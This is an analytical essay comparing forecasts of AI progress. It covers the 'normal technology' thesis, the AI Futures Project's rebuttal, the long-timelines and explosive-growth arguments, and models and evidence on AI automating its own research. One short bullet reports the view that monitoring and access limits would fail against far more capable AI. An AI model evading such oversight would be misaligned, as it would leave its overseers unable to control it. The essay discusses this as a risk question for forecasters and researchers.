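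To show that no threshold is observable, they imagine a better version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run code. This version always finds the right page or program. It could beat any human at chess by downloading a chess engine. It would meet some definitions of AGI, yet it could not learn a new skill from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks. Experts could argue indefinitely about whether it qualified as AGI.

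Crossing any such threshold would also have no immediate effects, because companies would still have to build products, train staff and reorganise. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have on the world, but they have to define it by properties of the system, and the same system can have very different effects in different settings. The authors conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

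This argument is stronger against public declarations of AGI than against the AI Futures Project's milestones, such as the automated coder. An AI company's managers could tell whether they had an automated coder, because the definition depends on their own preferences and the first effects would appear inside the company.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with the claim that adoption is slow. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, but a doctor can consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a number that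 Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote the reply, found believable. The group argues that because AI is so general and in some ways so like a person, professionals can use it as they would an assistant, and often do so against their employer's rules.

In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that deployment is not diffusion. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks like transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

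The two surveys' results are too far apart for them to have measured the same behaviour. But both surveys are about individual doctors, and neither shows hospitals reorganising around AI. Informal use is good evidence against the idea that professionals will wait until AI is proven safe, but it is much weaker evidence about adaptation, the stage that took decades with electricity.

The group's stronger argument is that the world could change quickly even if most of the economy does not adopt AI. Its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies, which face little regulation, could start the self-improvement loop by themselves. Superintelligent AI could then help remove remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group concedes that factories and robots would take more effort. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly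 left military AI out of their essay, so it does not directly address one of the three main adopters in the group's scenario.

In discussing the speed limits to learning, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It suggests that self-driving cars needed decades because current AI learns so little from each example, and that future AI may not share this weakness. The comparison shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades, but it doesn't show when AI will learn as efficiently as people do. An AI that learned more from each clinical trial would also still have to wait for the patients' results.

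Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI research would be automated gradually rather than in one sudden moment of self-improvement. The group replies that its own model contains no sudden jumps either. The model's curves are continuous but become very steep, and the group compares them to the face of Everest.

It makes a similar objection to the supposed limits on human performance. It accepts that chance makes some forecasting errors unavoidable but argues that the limit need not be at the level of today's best teams. In 1980, before researchers identified superforecasters and found better ways to combine their judgements, someone might have thought that professional pundits had reached the limit. It also argues that "superintelligence" can be a useful word without an exact scale, just as people can say that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew.

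The last three disagreements are about risk.

- **Control.** The group values monitoring and restricted access as early measures but expects them to fail against AI much more capable than its supervisors. It compares this to defending against a national intelligence service, when an organisation must also be sure of its own agents' loyalty.
- **Speculative risk.** Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, whose risk they think further observation is unlikely to settle. The group finds the distinction incoherent, since forecasters of nuclear war also rely on judgement and disagree widely. It recalls that in early 2020 some people dismissed a global pandemic because the danger still rested on unproven assumptions.
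- **Distant risk.** The group could not get a date for transformative AI from the two authors and guessed from their analogies that they meant 50 to 100 years. Even then, it argues, early preparation would be worthwhile, as it would have been for antibiotic resistance.

### Why a middle position is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor think most attempts to split the difference between *AI 2027* and their own thesis fail, because each is a complete worldview with its own account of cause and effect. Someone who thinks superintelligence could overcome any practical obstacle can't easily add a 30-year delay for hospitals, and a better model gives no reason for an earlier forecast to someone who thinks the obstacles lie outside the models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that its release was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day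 would be no reason to disagree. They accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

The difference also affects what each side wants to discuss. When the *AI 2027* team asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor say it will look much like 2025. When the team presses them about 2035 or 2045, they decline to write a scenario, because they think the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. Alexander was surprised that they had said so little about recursive self-improvement, which is central to his view. They replied that a better technical design would not remove obstacles outside the system, so self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is therefore more important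 to their argument than the main text suggests.

The authors overstate the lack of middle ground, since they also say that their economic and safety arguments overlap little and that a person can coherently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), where he discussed whether AI is normal. He agreed with them about slow effects on jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

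Their response, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), makes explicit a limit of the diffusion argument, which is that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case against drastic measures to prevent misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They have also worked with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of their points of agreement.

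### What they kept and revised in 2026

AI coding advanced quickly in 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor treated software engineering as a test of their thesis. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but engineers still have to work out what customers need, then test the software, maintain it and take responsibility for it.

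In his keynote, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging had been about a third of the work. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, a 100-hour project would take 67 hours, so an engineer would be only one and a half times as productive. He also thinks the outer layers of the work are growing.

The AI Futures Project's model has a similar structure, since its automated coder still leaves people to supply research taste. The two sides disagree about whether AI will learn to make the decisions itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better capabilities alone will not overcome resistance in the outer layers. The absence of mass layoffs so far can't establish this, because current AI may not be good enough at those layers yet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, makes the related objection that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if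 AI is not continuous with past technologies.

Narayanan argues that autonomous agents have progressed slowly because their reliability has lagged behind their accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. The benchmarks his team examined did not distinguish between these two cases. The team measured agents' consistency, their robustness to small changes in the environment, whether they could tell when they had failed, and how much damage their failures did. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he said, an agent can have two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are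 high, and running without human involvement. He presents this as a limit of current agents and hopes that reliability will improve.

The clearest revision is about recursive self-improvement. In 2025 the two authors thought the field was "nowhere close" to it. By July 2026 Narayanan called it achievable in the lab and asked his audience to suppose that a company managed it within a year. He defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he still denied that self-improvement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

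His reason was that people conflate four different things: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them guarantees any of the others. A company might claim self-improvement because a model had tried thousands of small changes to its successor and kept the ones that worked, but that would fall far short of replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. He expects progress to be fastest where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and much slower in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. He offered explanations for AI's weakness at creativity but called them hypotheses that still need evidence.

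His team was already looking for some. It gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that scientists had solved but not yet published, then asked those scientists to judge the results. According to their list of essays in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in August from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are few, and the conclusion covers only current agents, but these studies test the short-timelines view much more directly than employment figures do.

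Narayanan also became more certain that AI would transform the economy. In May 2025 he and Kapoor had called this uncertain even in the long term. In the 2026 keynote he said it would definitely happen, though it might take a couple of decades, and that existing models were already capable enough once people had dealt with the obstacles to using them. That would put the transformation in the mid-2040s, far sooner than the 50 to 100 years the AI Futures Project had guessed. Alexander's forecasts for knowledge work point to roughly the same period, but he thinks superhuman AI will probably exist by then. Narayanan, by contrast, expects people using AI to remain ahead of AI working alone, provided they fight to stay in control.

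## A third view: long timelines followed by very fast growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to take about two decades to automate remote work, and then to make the economy grow roughly ten times as fast as it does now. Both worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome they describe. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, Erdil estimated that AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. They think the economy could then grow by more than 30% a year. At 30%, it would double every 2.6 years.

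Erdil and Besiroglu's dates are close to Narayanan's, but he thinks existing models are already capable enough, while they think the models still lack many of the skills that ordinary jobs require. They expect AI to spread through the economy soon after models gain those skills. Erdil told Patel that people overestimate the power of regulation because they think of housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where much less was at stake.

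They also reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did the changes happening at the same time in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

### Which trend to extrapolate

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that no existing trend leads to full automation within two or three years. No benchmark measured how much remote work AI could do, and extending the decline in labour's share of the US economy would put full automation a century or more away. He thinks revenue is the most reliable trend, especially that of NVIDIA, which sells chips to most of the industry and publishes its accounts every quarter.

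He then estimates how much revenue would correspond to full automation. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a naive worldwide figure would be $30 trillion. He lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

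Erdil expects the growth of AI revenue to slow. Between early 2023 and early 2025, NVIDIA's annualized revenue rose by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but at most twice more after 2000, adjusted for inflation. He therefore assumes that the growth rate of AI revenue will fall by about 30% each time that revenue doubles. His median estimate is that remote work will be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance that it takes ten years or less.

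He says the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown would still lead to a multi-decade forecast. A simple calculation suggests that a mild slowdown would not lead to a forecast that long. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes one year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time needed for seven doublings |
|---|---|
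| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (revenue rises by a fixed amount each year) | 127 years |

The revenue target matters just as much. Employers would pay for AI only if it cost less than the wages it replaced, and chips are only part of that cost. If NVIDIA collected a tenth of the wage bill, its revenue would need to double fewer than four times, which would take about six years even with a 30% slowdown.

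NVIDIA has since grown much faster than Erdil expected. Its revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Annualized revenue rose by about $50 billion a quarter and was still doubling every year. Companies buy chips partly in the hope of future income, so these sales don't prove that AI is doing twice as much work. But Erdil chose this measure, and so far it fits the seven- or eight-year extrapolation better than his slower one.

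### Why better software would not be enough

Forecasts of two or three years therefore depend on AI progress speeding up, usually because AI automates AI research. Erdil doubts this because researchers need compute and data as well as ideas, and because many improvements work only at a large scale. He calls his arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for several months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

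Erdil also expected that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, that expectation was wrong. But a twofold acceleration while companies keep adding chips is still far from the runaway software progress he thinks unlikely.

### Moravec's paradox

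Erdil and Besiroglu expect a long wait mainly because of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Machines quickly became good at things most people find hard, such as chess and long multiplication, but they struggle with things almost everyone can do, such as picking up a cup or changing a plan when something goes wrong. The usual explanation is that evolution has had a very long time to improve perception, movement and the pursuit of goals, but hardly any time to improve the abilities people use to play chess.

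In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed how to tell which skills evolution has optimized. Computers needed roughly 100,000 times as much compute to play chess like a world champion as to play like a club player. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so this wide range of ability suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess. The best and worst runners are much closer in ability. Erdil infers that a skill in which people differ little will probably be hard to automate, although he accepts that there are exceptions.

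The economy relies mostly on these common skills, because nearly every worker has to follow a plan, notice mistakes and adapt, while few prove theorems for a living. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get out of a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, but it was stuck there for days when it played the game. Erdil concluded that a model could have all the knowledge a task requires and still fail at it.

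Besiroglu gave Patel a rough way to estimate the timing. Over about ten years, AI had gained roughly one major ability, such as playing complex games or using language, for every 1,000-fold increase in training compute. He thought compute could grow another 1,000 to 10,000 times before it used a considerable share of world output. At the earlier rate, that growth would add only about one more major ability, while remote work might require several, including acting coherently over long periods and fully understanding images and sound.

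Patel objected that reasoning had also looked distant, yet companies achieved it with a little extra training on existing language models, so skill at long tasks might come as easily. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight, after years of work on chips, data and efficiency. Counting abilities is a weak basis for predicting a date, because people can divide human ability into as many or as few parts as they like.

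Erdil also applies the paradox to how much computing AI workers will need. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the online research that AI agents do. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on more ordinary work, so that the first AI systems able to do all remote work will need at least as much computing as the brains of the workers they replace.

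Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. On that basis, all the NVIDIA data centre chips that existed at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, then in 20 years $10 trillion a year would pay for about 10²⁶ operations per second, around ten times the total for all human brains. He thinks this is a natural point at which AI's work might overtake people's.

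This calculation probably gives too late a date. Remote workers are only a fraction of humanity, so replacing them would require much less computing than all human brains provide. Companies could also use their scarce chips to run AI that works faster than people in the few jobs where speed matters most. Erdil replies that AI has not been unusually productive so far, since the industry's revenue per top-end chip was only about $10,000 a year, close to world output per person, and had not grown since ChatGPT was released. But revenue includes only what suppliers collect, and users may gain much more.

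### From automated labour to explosive growth

The argument for explosive growth starts from the fact that people can't manufacture more workers. Adding 10% more labour raises output by about 6%. If a country doubles its machinery and buildings but not its workforce, output rises by only about a third. If AI can do the work, the country can also double its workforce by building chips and robots, which doubles output. Investing part of that output then adds more AI workers. Growth could speed up further if a larger economy also discovers better methods.

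Epoch AI built this argument into an economic model, which it described in *GATE* (2025). The model is a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and data centres, and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms.
2. Companies use some of the resulting compute to train AI that can do more kinds of task, and the rest to run "digital workers" that do those tasks.
3. Digital workers, people, machinery and natural resources produce output.
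4. Households consume part of the output, and the rest pays for more investment.

In this model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time, counting future consumption somewhat less. This avoids assumptions about competition between AI companies, but no real investor has the planner's knowledge or collects all the benefits.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in the model could exceed 20% a year once AI could do only 30% of all economically useful tasks. It reached 30% a year when AI could do about 50–70% of them. They had expected the remaining tasks to hold growth back much more through the Baumol effect, in which the work that people still have to do becomes the bottleneck when other work becomes cheap.

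GATE includes this effect. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so abundant labour in one task is a poor replacement for scarce labour in another. But displaced workers can move to the scarce tasks. At that elasticity, if all tasks were equally important, AI did 30% of them for free, and all workers moved to the other 70%, the economy would gain as much as if it had about 2.5 times as many workers. Spread over five years, that is equivalent to the workforce growing by 20% a year. If AI did half the tasks, the gain would be almost sixfold. If displaced workers could not find other work, the two gains would be only 1.7-fold and 2.9-fold. The remaining human tasks still limit output, but at a level far above today's.

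Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that investors were unsure what AI could automate, that AI companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, and that displaced workers never moved to other tasks. When AI could do 40% of tasks, the modeled economy still grew 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak.

The model's short-run results are much less credible. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the more cautious assumptions about investors and research lower that share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between these amounts and real spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they acknowledge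 the model may be wrong. An error in the model seems more likely, since the same settings produce a growth rate that they reject.

The model also assumes answers to much of what the two schools dispute. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the model assumes that enough compute and innovation can eventually automate any task, and that software can replace people even in physical work, without robots. It includes no separate delay while firms learn to use AI. It also leaves out progress in other technologies and a software intelligence explosion, which biases it towards slower growth. GATE is therefore better evidence about what could happen once AI can do most work and firms use it than about when that will be. Potlogea and Ho themselves recommend only moderate confidence, and they criticise people who are nearly certain either that explosive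 growth will happen or that it won't.

### Why the gains would not come from a laboratory

Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who was also a researcher at Epoch AI, set out the case for broad automation in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that AI that did all research and development and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect automating ordinary work to be worth more.

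US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research and development accounted for an estimated 0.4 percentage points of this, or about a fifth. About half came from giving each worker more machinery, buildings and other capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning through practice and the spread of existing knowledge. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A company that wants to earn money from AI therefore has more reason to sell it for work outside research.

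Other firms can copy a discovery without paying for it, so the statistics may understate the value of research. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research explained all growth in total factor productivity, 10% more research spending would raise output by only about 3%, half the effect of 10% more labour. This is good evidence about research at its present scale, but it can't show what would happen if AI increased research effort a thousandfold.

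They also think AI will do many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They listed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight involved handling samples, using equipment or directing complicated studies. The example supports their point about medical research better than their doubts about automating AI research, because people do AI research mostly on computers. AI companies also know their own work best and have a strong reason to automate it early, even if it is no easier to automate than other remote work.

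In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its authors agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything. He thought the argument still held, because such AI would have far more ordinary work to do than research.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the public will see the transformation coming. Several waves of automation would displace many workers before growth became explosive, and public opinion would change long before then. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, by contrast, the decisive changes happen first inside a few companies.

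### The same economics with shorter dates

Barnett also expects AI's main effect to come from vast numbers of AI workers doing routine jobs, and he finds Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" misleading. Yet in their podcast, recorded in early 2025, he and Erdil disagreed widely on when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for several years in a row. Erdil gave a median of about 35 years and Barnett 10 to 15.

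Most of the difference between Barnett and Erdil comes from how hard they think it will be for AI to acquire the skills it lacks. Barnett had watched an AI agent get stuck in loops on simple web pages, even though a chatbot could probably have explained how to continue. He thought a few years of larger-scale training might fix such failures, and that perhaps only one or two major gaps remained. Erdil saw much slower progress in carrying out plans than in mathematics, with no clear trend to extrapolate, and he suspected that solving one problem would reveal others.

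Neither Erdil nor Barnett relied on a long diffusion gap. At the time, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years, only five years before his date for 5% growth. Barnett expected the capabilities needed for 30% growth in 10 to 15 years, but growth at that rate in about 20. He was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would cause such growth. At 75%, the chance of 30% growth reaches one half only when the chance that the AI exists has reached two thirds, so his doubt alone makes the median date for growth later than the median date for the AI.

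A person can therefore accept the argument for explosive growth whether they expect it in the 2030s or the 2060s. Evidence that AI agents are improving quickly would favour Barnett's dates over Erdil's, but it would not be a reason to think the growth would start in a research laboratory.

Barnett also asked Erdil, who had already shortened his forecast, why he didn't go all the way to a shorter one. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to show a bias. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 discussion, he had given a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, while Ajeya Cotra gave 13 and Kokotajlo four. But he soon revised again, from about 30 years in the podcast to about 20 in his April 2025 essay, although the podcast and the essay may not define remote work in exactly the same way. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* judged that progress had been substantially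 faster than in Erdil's median scenario, and that Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive.

### How their expectations have fared

Erdil considered his revenue forecast his most important mistake. In 2023 he thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year a decade later. By early 2025 he found OpenAI's own forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible, and expected the company to earn about $12 billion in 2025. The Axios report *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, OpenAI could pass $100 billion well before 2029, in which case Erdil would have underestimated revenue again.

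Besiroglu had already told Patel that $100 billion would not change his mind much, since people pay that much for all sorts of things. He gave the $100 billion figure about a 40% chance, and said that $500 billion would change his view considerably. He would also revise his view if AI could finish a newly released video game it had never seen, without using online guides.

The evidence on agents is more favourable to this view. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cites findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tested agents in early 2026 on parts of his own work, including rebuilding the web page for GATE. He expected AI to manage such tasks within a few years, but he did not expect to lose his job by early 2029. Erdil had made the same distinction between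 tasks and jobs when he told Patel that booking flights is only a small part of what a travel agent does.

Besiroglu moved his date later between 2023 and 2025, while most forecasters moved theirs earlier. FutureSearch found that everyone in its comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, but it did not say whether Besiroglu or Erdil was among them. The freelance results are also a poor guide to how long the wait will be, because MIT FutureTech notes that, on METR's evidence, AI can go from almost always failing at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

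## Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

Both schools accept that more chips help AI research. They disagree about whether better algorithms alone would keep progress accelerating if AI took over the researchers' work while the stock of chips stayed the same. Such acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion. Erdil thinks one is unlikely, while many of the forecasts with the shortest timelines partly rely on one.

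### When progress accelerates

Economists who study the question usually start from a simple equation, adapted from a 1995 model of how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × F^k

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. A doubles when a company needs half as much compute to train a model to the same standard. F is research input, which combines researchers with the compute they use for experiments.

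k measures the payoff from more research. If k is 1, doubling the input doubles the progress. k falls below 1 when teams duplicate one another's work. b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is 1 and research input stays constant, the percentage growth rate of A halves each time A doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so F grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then A^(k−b), which rises over time only if k is larger than b, meaning that r = k/b exceeds 1.

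If b is 1, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if the first takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 10 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1 year 11 months |

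At r = 1.2 the equation also implies infinitely good software after 31 months. Real software has limits, so the equation can describe only the early part of an explosion.

Automating research could still matter a lot even if r were below 1. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year, r is 0.7, and AI suddenly raises research input tenfold. Progress is then five times as fast at first, and it slows to its old pace only once software is about 200 times as efficient as at the start. That takes about two and a half years, instead of the five or so it would have taken at the old pace.

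### Estimates of r

When software improves at a steady percentage rate, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to estimate r. One study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by two thirds each year, which means efficiency tripled. Staff at leading companies and the stock of chips also each roughly tripled per year. That makes r about 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

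Other estimates of software progress, by Gundlach, Ho, Whitfill and their colleagues, give very different answers. The table converts them to r on the assumption that research input triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, earlier study | 3-fold | 1.0 |
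| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, later study | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates conflict partly because they cover different stages of training. Companies have made large gains in the later stages, when they teach an existing language model to reason or use tools, and a study of the first stage leaves these gains out. Researchers also have little reliable information about how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024.

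Research input is just as hard to measure. Companies publish at most their total headcount, which includes salespeople, and outsiders don't know how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI assistants. If research input had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, the estimate of r would be 1.6 rather than 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research, which is some evidence against explosive AI progress. But it doesn't settle whether AI can supply the extra research itself.

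A more serious problem is that companies were adding both researchers and chips during the years these estimates cover. An r based on that period reflects what happens when both grow, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with more researchers and no more chips.

### How scarce chips could hold research back

A company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the two have equal weights. Research input is then

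F = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/L)

where L is labour, C is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. If labour grows tenfold, research input rises only to 1.8. Even unlimited labour can do no more than double it. Once research input is near that ceiling, better software no longer increases it, and with b at 1 each further doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the last.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
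|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on labour's weight in the formula. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour's weight were also a third, unlimited labour would raise research input by only 50%.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at leading AI companies. It examines how the companies' mix of the two varied with their relative prices. If companies replace researchers with chips whenever chips become cheaper, the two must be good substitutes. In the baseline model they are, so limited compute might not stop research from accelerating. A second model, which accounts for the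 growing size of the experiments that matter, gives an elasticity near zero, which implies that adding labour without more compute would achieve almost nothing.

The two results differ because they measure compute differently. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a fixed size on the same chips, so compute for experiments is less scarce than it looks. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, each test uses a large share of the company's chips no matter how efficient the software is.

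Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had poor data on wages and research compute, and they now belong to the group led by Cunningham that calls their findings inconclusive. The companies also chose their own mix of staff and chips, perhaps for reasons unrelated to price. The study does show that the conclusion depends on how large an experiment AI labs must run before they can trust its result.

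Training compute might impose a separate limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that recent algorithms help large models more than small ones, so companies may be unable to benefit from better algorithms without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further improvement has no effect.

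Companies may have found algorithms suited to large models simply because they expected more chips every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed number of chips, so past progress may understate what they could find if they tried.

People could also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two effects of better AI, which can do more research per chip and can take over tasks that only people could do before. The paper treats research tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so the second effect can matter more.

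Suppose research consists of equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. If AI supplies unlimited labour for half the tasks and everyone moves to the other half, effective labour rises fourfold. If only a quarter of the tasks still need people, it rises sixteenfold. More efficient AI could not raise either figure, because AI labour is already unlimited. The paper leaves out the compute that experiments need. With that included, by the formula above, sixteen times the labour would still give less than twice the research input.

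### What the companies measure

AI companies have published several measures of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic also compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers, and found that Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. It said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models.

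These figures show that AI now does a lot of work inside the companies, but not how much it speeds up research. The difference is clearest for code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

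Even when AI makes engineers much faster, overall AI progress speeds up by much less. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI made engineers at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. The rest comes from more training compute and data. If algorithms account for 70%, an overall speed-up of 1.175 times means that they were improving only 1.25 times as fast as they would have without AI.

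Surveys produce higher numbers, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI tools let them produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, but METR treats such surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence. In a review published the same month, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

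Experts can therefore draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some saw AI's role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. IFP, an American think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would accelerate capabilities.

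### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff studied the question much more directly in 2026. They examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they could see scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

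METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR roughly estimates that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

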